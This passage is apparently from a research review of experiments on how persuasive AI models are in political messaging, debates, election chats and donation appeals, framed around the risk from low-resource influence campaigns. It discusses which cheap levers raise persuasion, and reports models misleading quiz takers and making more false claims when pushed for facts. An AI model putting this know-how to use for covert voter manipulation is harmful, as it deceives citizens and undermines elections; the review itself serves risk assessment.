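This study compared the models' messages with ten human-written ones that had already proved persuasive in earlier research, and no model did significantly better. Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, did not do significantly worse than Claude 3 Opus. Anyone can download Qwen1.5-7B and run it without the developer's supervision, so an attacker with few resources who only wants short political messages has little need for the most advanced AI.

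The study doesn't cover models trained specifically to persuade, which might do better at any size. Its ceiling also doesn't apply to live conversation, where Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2026 experiment that AI was more persuasive than human experts.

### Tailoring a message to its reader

An AI can write a separate message for every voter, which a human writer cannot do. Its greatest advantage in one-way text might therefore be in political microtargeting, which means choosing messages to suit a person's characteristics.

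Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested this on 8,587 Americans. Participants gave ten facts about themselves, such as their age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message on the spot. Some participants got a message tailored to between one and nine of their real characteristics, others got one tailored to false ones, and others got a generic message. A control group read nothing, and the figures are attitude points relative to that group.

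| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to false characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, tailoring messages to the reader did not make them more persuasive, and on China and NATO the generic message did significantly better. Tailoring to nine characteristics worked no better than tailoring to one. Messages tailored to false characteristics were half as persuasive as generic ones. A small group that cannot afford reliable voter data would probably do better to write one strong message for everyone.

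Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that GPT-4 had barely personalised the messages, and that demographic facts are a crude basis for personalisation compared with psychological traits. In their own paper, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the recipient's psychological profile. The paper combined seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total.

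In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first objection but said they had never claimed that personalisation cannot work. They rejected the second because party, race and age strongly shape political opinions and campaigns can get data on them, which is rarely true of personality profiles. They also pointed out that their experiment was large and measured changes in attitude directly, unlike several of the studies their critics cited.

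Later evidence so far favours the sceptics. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Better data or models could change this, but the experiments give an attacker with few resources little reason to buy personal data to customise single messages.

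### Texts that only seem persuasive

Researchers disagree about tailoring partly because they measure persuasion differently. Bai and colleagues contrast two experiments. In one, people rated tailored messages as more persuasive. In the other, tailored messages raised support for a policy no more than a generic message did. The two findings are compatible, because a reader can rate an argument as persuasive without changing their mind.

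Ratings are popular because they are easy to collect: researchers can show each person several texts and ask how convincing they are, without needing a control group or having to detect a shift of two or three points. But *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, notes that the link between an argument's perceived and actual effectiveness has proved fairly weak.

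The mismatch has several causes. Someone who already supports a smoking ban may give a message in its favour the highest rating, although their view can hardly shift any further. An opponent may rate the same message as weak and still become slightly less opposed. People may also give the answer they think is expected, or try to guess what would convince others, which they do badly. Participants who tried to choose the most persuasive of Bai and colleagues' messages gained less than a point by doing so.

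The propaganda experiment shows the opposite mismatch. Only 38.7% of readers thought the original articles trustworthy, yet the articles nearly doubled the share who agreed with their claims. A study that measured persuasion by trust would have badly underestimated their effect. Conversely, an attacker who asks an AI for the most convincing-looking text, or selects text by how convincing it looks, may get something that reads well but doesn't change readers' views.

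### The average result and newer models

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants. Because the studies used different scales, the meta-analysis converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, with a small correction for studies with few participants.

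On average, the AI systems and the humans were about equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If individual answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the AI's lead would be half a point, with a plausible range from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead.

Results vary a lot around the average, and about three quarters of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain it by the AI model, the subject matter, and whether the AI wrote one message or held a conversation. None of these factors made a significant difference on its own. When analyzed together, they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, and one-way messages did markedly worse than conversations.

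That explanation is weaker than it looks. Hölbling and colleagues used five variables to explain only 12 results, so a close fit was likely even if the variables had little real influence, and they themselves warn of overfitting. In the combined analysis, GPT-3 also comes out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The variation is real, but there are too few studies to say confidently what causes it.

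The average also mixes very different comparisons. The human writers include both amateurs and working propagandists. Five results come from conversations, and two come from health messages that people only rated for effectiveness. The average leaves out the experiment with consultants. None of the seven studies used a model newer than GPT-4 to write one-way text, so the average is a poor guide to what current models can do.

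Newer evidence leans towards AI. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, with writers who had an academic background in behavioural science and with ordinary Americans who had a financial incentive to raise as much as possible. Participants read six social media posts appealing for charity donations, rated them, and could donate part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5's appeals outperformed the human ones whether they were generic, tailored to the reader or tailored to the wrong person.

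The study suggests that models after GPT-4 may have gone from matching human experts to modestly outperforming them in short one-way appeals. However, ten cents is a very small sacrifice, people resist giving to charity less than changing their politics, and behavioural scientists are not professional fundraisers. Matching human writers was already enough to make models useful to a campaign that would otherwise pay people to write posts.

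## AI and trained persuaders in conversation

In a conversation, a persuader can hear people's objections and reply to them, while someone writing a post has to guess what readers will object to. This might favour people, who have argued with each other all their lives, or AI, which can answer almost any objection within a second. Early experiments compared AI with untrained people. Later ones included debating champions and professional fundraisers, and AI was more persuasive than they were too.

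### Debates and quizzes against ordinary people

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant faced either another participant or GPT-4 and argued a randomly chosen side for ten minutes. Before and after the debate, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

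When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. If we ignore ties, this means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64% of the time (1.81 divided by 2.81). The 81% estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 26% to 161%. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were only 22% higher, which could be due to chance.

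The original article concluded that GPT-4 owed its advantage to personal information. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fixed a calculation error in *Author Correction*. In the corrected results, GPT-4 with personal information was no longer significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it. This fits the experiments on written messages, where tailoring added little.

The human debaters were weak opponents because they had to argue for a side they might not believe in, with almost no time to prepare and no reward for winning. But GPT-4 was limited too. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it wrote less than the humans did. Participants recognised it as an AI in about three debates out of four. This did not obviously make them resist it, since those who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's view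 than those who thought they were facing a human.

For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 crowd workers. Most took a ten-question quiz, with two possible answers per question, and earned money for correct answers. The others earned money by persuading quiz takers to choose a particular answer, so they had a reason to try. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader either the right answer or the wrong one to promote. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the persuader for some of the quiz takers.

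| How often quiz takers chose the promoted answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| When it was right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| When it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude's lead over humans was largest when it was misleading people. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points when a human argued for the wrong answer and by 15.1 when Claude did. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model, was significantly better than the humans only at promoting wrong answers.

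Claude started the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point per question, which would leave a lead of about four by the tenth. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude promoted the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments later took its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. This drop did not occur with human persuaders. A campaign that repeatedly deceives the same people might therefore lose much of the benefit of using AI, at least if those people can tell when it is wrong, which they often can't in politics.

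### Candidates in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversations with AI change whom people want to vote for. The experiments included no human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI is better than people at this, but they do show how far AI can move opinions about candidates voters already know.

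In the American experiment, 2,306 people chatted with an AI before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers had told them that the AI was neutral, but it argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It focused on the policy issue or personal quality that the participant had called most important. Each conversation lasted three rounds. Similar experiments preceded the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

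| Election | Difference in candidate preference, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Difference in intended votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada | 10.0 | 8.4 for Mark Carney, 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 | 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki |

Each figure is the gap between people who talked to one candidate's AI and people who talked to the rival's. If both AIs were equally persuasive, a gap of 10 points would mean each moved people about 5 points. The figures therefore can't be compared with attitude points, which are measured against a neutral control group.

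The Canadian and Polish figures come from conversations in which the AI could use facts and evidence. When the researchers told it not to use them, the gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. In Poland, the gap hardly changed when they stopped the AI from personalising its arguments.

American voters' views probably shifted less because they had firmer opinions of the candidates. Lin and colleagues also asked 500 people about a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer would have had a settled view. Among those without strong opinions, support differed by almost 23 points depending on whether the AI had argued for or against it. This matches the propaganda experiment, where views on obscure claims also changed a lot.

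The effect on a candidate's opponents was larger than the American average. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. In *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) describe this as roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. Political adverts have very small effects, so this is less impressive than it sounds.

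In the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one reviewer objected that someone who moves from 100 to 98 on a preference scale has conceded almost nothing. Changes in voting intentions partly answer this objection. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to the pro-Harris AI, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked to the pro-Trump AI, though nobody checked how participants actually voted. Another reviewer doubted that such small shifts would matter in a national election, where voters hear many competing messages.

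Covert campaigns sometimes try to discourage the other side's supporters from voting. The American experiment offers little evidence that a short chat with an AI can do this. The AIs made supporters of the candidate they argued for more likely to say they would vote, by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, but had no significant effect on the other candidate's supporters.

When Lin and colleagues contacted the Americans again more than a month later, they had kept about a third of their initial change in preference. If everyone who did not return had gone back to their old view, the figure would be a quarter. However, the two groups' candidate preferences did not differ significantly at that point, so it is uncertain how much of the effect lasted.

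### Champions, canvassers and tournament winners

The strongest evidence comes from four studies that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. These studies also supplied the scores for crowd workers, amateurs, canvassers and debaters in the first section. The first three covered ten British policy questions, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

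The researchers went to unusual lengths to find good human persuaders and help them do well:

- **Random lay people** were the crowd workers, who provided the baseline.
- **Selected amateurs** had the tournament itself as their practice. They learned only whether they had advanced, not how persuasive they had been.
- **Elite debaters** chose their issues, researched them in advance and held about five practice conversations each with real participants, which took about an hour and a half.
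- **Professional canvassers** received the issues a week early. They earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as the selected amateurs.

Expert persuaders could win bonuses of £1,000. The people they were trying to persuade earned about £12 an hour.

The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told the models to rely on facts and information, which had worked best in earlier research, but let the human persuaders argue however they liked.

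| Human persuaders | AI's lead in attitude points |
|---|---|
| Random lay people | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Selected amateurs | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

Across the first three studies combined, AI moved people by about 13 attitude points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters. In the first study alone, AI's lead was larger, at 6.0 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many people changed sides. Among participants who initially opposed the position their persuader defended, 48% of those who talked to AI supported it afterward, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

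Neither the average debater nor any individual human persuader beat the AI. After the researchers allowed for chance, individuals within each group were surprisingly similar, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. A debater two standard deviations above the average would therefore score 9.7. The researchers could detect no individual differences among the elite debaters, so they had to use the 0.7 estimate from the other groups.

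The humans' choice of approach made little difference either. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied more on facts, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. This counts against the idea that human warmth gives people an advantage AI can't match, at least when they are typing to strangers.

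### Coaching the debaters

The debaters might have lost because they had never learned what works in this kind of chat. None of the human persuaders had received any feedback on how persuasive they were. For the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what AI would have written at important moments.

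The 43 coached debaters still trailed AI by 4.1 points. The gap was 6.0 points in the first study, but these were separate experiments, so some or all of the improvement may be due to chance or to differences between them. Coaching barely changed how the debaters wrote. Their average message grew from 54 words to 59, and they took slightly longer over each one, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second.

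### Slowing the AI down

That difference in output explained most of AI's lead over the debaters. In the same study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to talk with a constrained AI, which had to write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them.

The waiting was easy to arrange, but the models did not reliably obey a word limit. The researchers therefore set each model a new target every day, so that its average would end up in the right place:

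new target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 61 over the first half of its conversations, its target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before each message | Attitude points behind unconstrained AI |
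|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |

AI tied with the coached debaters when it was limited to human speed and length. Since the software assigned people to the two versions at random, we can be fairly confident that the limits caused the 4.2-point drop. The experiment changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

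AI's skill and its volume both contribute to its success. Without the extra volume, AI was only as good as a coached champion, but it was still much better than an ordinary person. Subtracting the 4.2 points from its 8.2-point lead over random lay people leaves about half of that lead. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different sets of conversations.

In a covert operation, an account that pretends to be a person can't plausibly answer every comment with 300 words in under a second. Participants rated the constrained AI as more human by 7.5 points out of 100. A campaign that imitates people may therefore be only as persuasive as a good debater, which would still be a large improvement for a small group with no trained writers.

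### Claims, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues think writing more makes AI more persuasive because it leaves room for more facts. They used an automated system to count the checkable claims in each conversation and look them up online. Unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and constrained AI made about 12.

Differences in this number, the claim density, accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive 13 groups of human and AI persuaders were. The pattern was just as strong among the humans alone. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI no longer made a detectable difference.

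Participants' ratings are consistent with this. They rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower than the unconstrained AI on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them.

This evidence is good but weaker than the evidence for the speed limit, because the researchers did not randomly vary the number of claims while holding everything else constant. Persuaders who make more claims also tend to write more and may prepare better, although the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did. Every AI had instructions to use information, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well it could persuade by other means.

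Liu and colleagues had suggested instead that Claude's advantage in their quiz came partly from words of total certainty, such as "completely". That does not explain the later result, in which AI used fewer such words than the humans did. People may respond to confidence when choosing between two quiz answers and to information when thinking about a policy.

It is unclear why more claims should persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that people treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

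False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also almost completely unable to tell when a partner was misleading them. Their sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

The election experiments partly support this. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that AIs arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Yet in Canada, the AI arguing for Poilievre, the Conservative, gained him at least as many intended votes as Carney's AI gained for Carney. Someone who ignores accuracy therefore seems to lose little by it, as long as the audience can't check the claims. The quiz takers, who sometimes knew the right answer, were harder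 to fool a second time.

### Asking for real money

People can change an opinion on a questionnaire without giving anything up. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuader's effect on attitudes may not predict its effect on behaviour, and that conversations packed with information have been less effective at getting people to take political action. In their fourth study, they therefore asked people to give away money.

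The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, and the charity was Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36 each, so the cause was familiar to its canvassers. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

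| Persuader | Increase in the average donation compared with a control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Professional canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |

Claude raised about three times as much extra money as the canvassers. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect was small and imprecise, but the 14.7p gap between them is well beyond what chance would explain. Claude persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more. Participants also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, though people who have just agreed to donate may rate their partner highly on everything.

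This is a better test of behaviour than a questionnaire, but the stakes were tiny. Participants had only just received the bonus they were asked to give away, and they could do so with a click. Canvassers who normally persuade people to part with £36 may have skills that would not show up in a £1 decision. Persuading someone to change their vote is different again, since it costs them no money but may go against a loyalty they have held for decades.

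### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back, and 2,782 people from the first three studies rated the policies again, most of them about ten months after the original conversation.

| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
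| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

By the follow-up, AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, the humans' effect was no longer detectable, and AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. The researchers had not planned the follow-up in advance, but people who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, so a difference in who came back probably does not explain the result.

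The donation effect did not last. About four and a half months after their conversation, participants from the fourth study received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

A small effect survived until September, so at least some of the original change was probably real. People would be unlikely to give answers then simply to please a researcher they had dealt with the previous autumn. AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, although some psychologists would have expected its effect to fade faster because a rapid stream of claims leaves little time to think them through.

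For a campaign, the size of the decline matters more. A conversation in January would contribute little to a vote in November. In the other experiments, more than half of the effect on support for lower college fees remained after five weeks, and perhaps a third of the effect on American candidate preference remained after a month. These studies covered different subjects, so their results can't be combined into a single rate of decline, but an attacker with few resources would do best to reach people shortly before they vote, or repeatedly. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The quiz results suggest that they may not if people catch the AI in a mistake.

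### Typing live to paid strangers

Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to prevent anyone from using AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. These rules kept the comparison clean but slowed the humans down, and AI's advantage over the coached debaters came from speed. A professional with a file of prepared answers could make far more claims per minute. Employees of a real influence operation would have such a file and could also use AI to write for them. So the experiments show that AI beats experts who compose each message on the spot, but its lead over experts with good scripts may be smaller.

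The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation. AI's advantage held in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, and in people's first session as well as later ones, but no subgroup included people who would have refused to take part. A reviewer of the election experiments raised the same concern, suggesting that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. A separate problem is whether a campaign could get anyone to have such a conversation without paying them.

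An AI's persuasiveness may also depend on what people believe about it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. This would make a chatbot that openly belongs to one party less persuasive, but it would be less of a problem for a covert account unless someone exposed it.

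All of these experiments used text. Canvassers can't read faces or adjust their tone of voice when typing, so AI's lead of 5.9 points may not hold in person. The existing evidence suggests that text puts human persuaders at only a modest disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one large study in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and another in which skilled, sympathetic listening added nothing to the effect of a video call. They did not test experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople.

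The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the work and does not allow most of the transcripts to be released. Other researchers can check the statistics but can read only 24 of the conversations.

Finally, the persuaders and participants had never met. People often discuss politics with friends and relatives, whose messages can be unusually effective because the recipient trusts them, and no experiment has tested AI against someone the participant knows. This is a serious gap in judging whether AI could outweigh everything else a voter hears, but it matters less in judging whether AI could replace the staff of an influence operation. The employees in St Petersburg were also strangers to their audience and had to build trust in the Americans they pretended to be.

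## What makes a model persuasive

The models that beat debaters and canvassers were the best that four wealthy companies offered. An attacker with few resources could do as well only if the things that make a model persuasive are cheap or easy to copy, such as better instructions, which anyone can write. Only a few companies can afford to train a much larger model.

### Three experiments on 707 issues

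*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), is the largest study of what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Some people took part more than once, so the study's 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

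The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and its information about the participant. The table shows how much each change added to an average effect of about 9 attitude points.

| Change | Extra attitude points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Persuasion training for open-weight models | 2.3 |
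| Persuasion training for commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

Models were also more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. But the advantage may not last. In the first experiment, GPT-4o's conversations initially moved people by 8.8 points and its messages by 6.1. A month later, the effects were 3.2 and 3.0 points. The later figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a campaign working months before a vote might gain little from using conversations instead of ordinary posts, which are much easier to get people to see.

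### Size and ordinary training

The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved people by only about 1 point. The largest open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters and moved them by 8.7. Across all the models, the gain followed the logarithm of the computing power used in training:

extra attitude points = 1.59 × log₁₀(k)

Here k is the computing power used to train one model divided by that used to train another. Doubling the computing power adds about half a point. Single written messages had shown clearer signs that the gains level off as models grow, so the gains may continue to larger sizes in conversation.

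Among the commercial models alone, however, tenfold more computing power added only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The training that companies give a model after it has learned from its initial mass of text seems to matter more than size. The clearest evidence is that OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat its August 2024 version by 3.5 points, a gain that would take about 160 times as much computing power according to the formula above. The newer GPT-4o also beat GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

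OpenAI does not disclose what it changed, so the study can't show which part of the training made GPT-4o more persuasive. A small group could not copy that training, but it would not need to if it could use the finished model.

### Training a model to persuade

A developer can also train a model specifically to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two approaches. Training a model to imitate conversations that had changed people's minds made no significant difference. The second approach used a separate scoring model to choose, from several possible replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This helped, mostly with the weaker models.

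| Model | Attitude points without scoring | Attitude points with scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | 12.7 |

The two Llama results come from the second experiment and the others from the third. The commercial models may have gained less because their possible replies were more alike, which left the scoring model with less to choose between.

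The most worrying result is for Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Scoring raised its persuasive effect by 51%, to about the level of the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

That conclusion seems too strong for a group with very little money. The scoring model was trained on 56,283 conversations with real people. At nine minutes each and £12 an hour, the rate paid in the later contest with debaters, those conversations would cost about £100,000 in participant payments alone. The scoring model was also a version of GPT-4o, so the small model still depended on a commercial one.

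Simulated people might eventually replace some of the paid participants. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared how realistically simulated people changed their beliefs during a conversation. Ordinary language models playing the part scored 64 and a purpose-built simulator scored 81, compared with 80 for a human reference. These scores measure realism, so they don't establish that a model trained on simulated people would be better at persuading real ones.

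Imitation may also work better than it did in the *Science* study. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) had 835 people read political texts, most of them written by versions of a small open-weight model. Training on persuasive arguments increased the model's effect by 0.30 standard deviations, and a further stage of training, based on which arguments had worked better, added nothing. But the increase was measured against a version of the model that the researchers had already altered in other ways, not the ordinary model. GPT-4's texts also had no more effect than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the many experiments in which GPT-4 changed people's minds.

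Persuasion training therefore looks like a poor investment for an attacker with few resources. Even with its scoring model, Llama 3.1 8B was almost 3 points less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o without one. The attacker would probably gain more, at no cost, by waiting for a better model.

### Instructions and personal data

Changing a model's instructions is free. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions. One just told the model to be as persuasive as it could, and most of the others described a technique from research on persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

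Some sophisticated techniques did worse than no technique, including moral appeals and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a person's views and listens before arguing. Both came from research on human persuaders and may work better for people than for AI. An attacker without a background in psychology therefore seems to be at little disadvantage.

An attacker without personal data is also at little disadvantage. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, in the participant's own words. In later experiments they added nine other facts, such as age, education and party, and also used this information in the persuasion training. Personal data added 0.4 points on average, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. The study was large enough to establish that the effect is real, which smaller studies could not do, but the effect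 is much smaller than public concern about microtargeting would suggest.

One possible reason is that a chatbot learns about people as it talks to them. Someone who opposes a new railway because of the cost will probably say so, and the model can reply to that objection without knowing their age or party. A campaign could still use personal data to decide whom to contact, but these experiments did not test that use.

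### More claims, less accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them produce more checkable claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of attitude change. The number of claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that the researchers' changes produced, and for 75% among the commercial models. It was also the best explanation of why AI was more persuasive than human experts.

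The extra claims were less reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% as more accurate than not. When the newer GPT-4o concentrated on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than the older version's.

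The automated checker's ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers, with a correlation of 0.84. But the professionals checked only 198 messages, all from the older GPT-4o. The checker may have been less reliable on the models with the worst accuracy.

To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, the researchers picked out the 500 conversations in which the combination of model, training, instructions and personal data was likely to be most persuasive.

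| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on those who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | about 26 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one false claim in the average conversation and seven in the most persuasive ones. But the number of accurate claims also rose, from about 5 to 16, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether the false claims helped persuade people.

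The best evidence suggests that false claims mostly did not make models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once they adjusted for the total number of claims. They also told Llama 3.1 405B to invent information, and its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. This was a weak test because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that made false claims much more often might have had a different effect.

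The most likely explanation for the loss of accuracy is that a model required to produce many claims runs out of good ones and starts to include doubtful ones. If so, the loss is a side effect that better training could reduce. Training by imitation made the claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without making the models less persuasive.

Even the most persuasive conversations consisted mainly of accurate claims, presumably selected to favour one side. A campaign can therefore persuade people without lying, which would make it hard for fact-checkers to counter.

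### Seven commercial models compared

The newest models in the *Science* study were from early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later models on 19,145 Americans. It compared some of them with a real form of campaigning, a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing the case.

In the first experiment, in August 2025, four models argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. On average, they raised the share of people who supported this by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. The chatbot in the researchers' earlier study had raised support by about 13 points.

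The models also did better than a video when they argued against a higher minimum wage, with an effect of 13.6 percentage points compared with an estimated 5.9. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers estimated the video's effect by adapting a result from their earlier study.

Neither comparison measures skill alone. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote more than 600 words and could answer objections, while the video lasted a minute at most. The results do show that a conversation with AI can be more persuasive than a standard campaign video among people who agree to the conversation.

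In November 2025, a second experiment tested newer models, which always argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows the percentage-point gain for the side the model argued for.

| Model | Overall | Simple instruction to persuade | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
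| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

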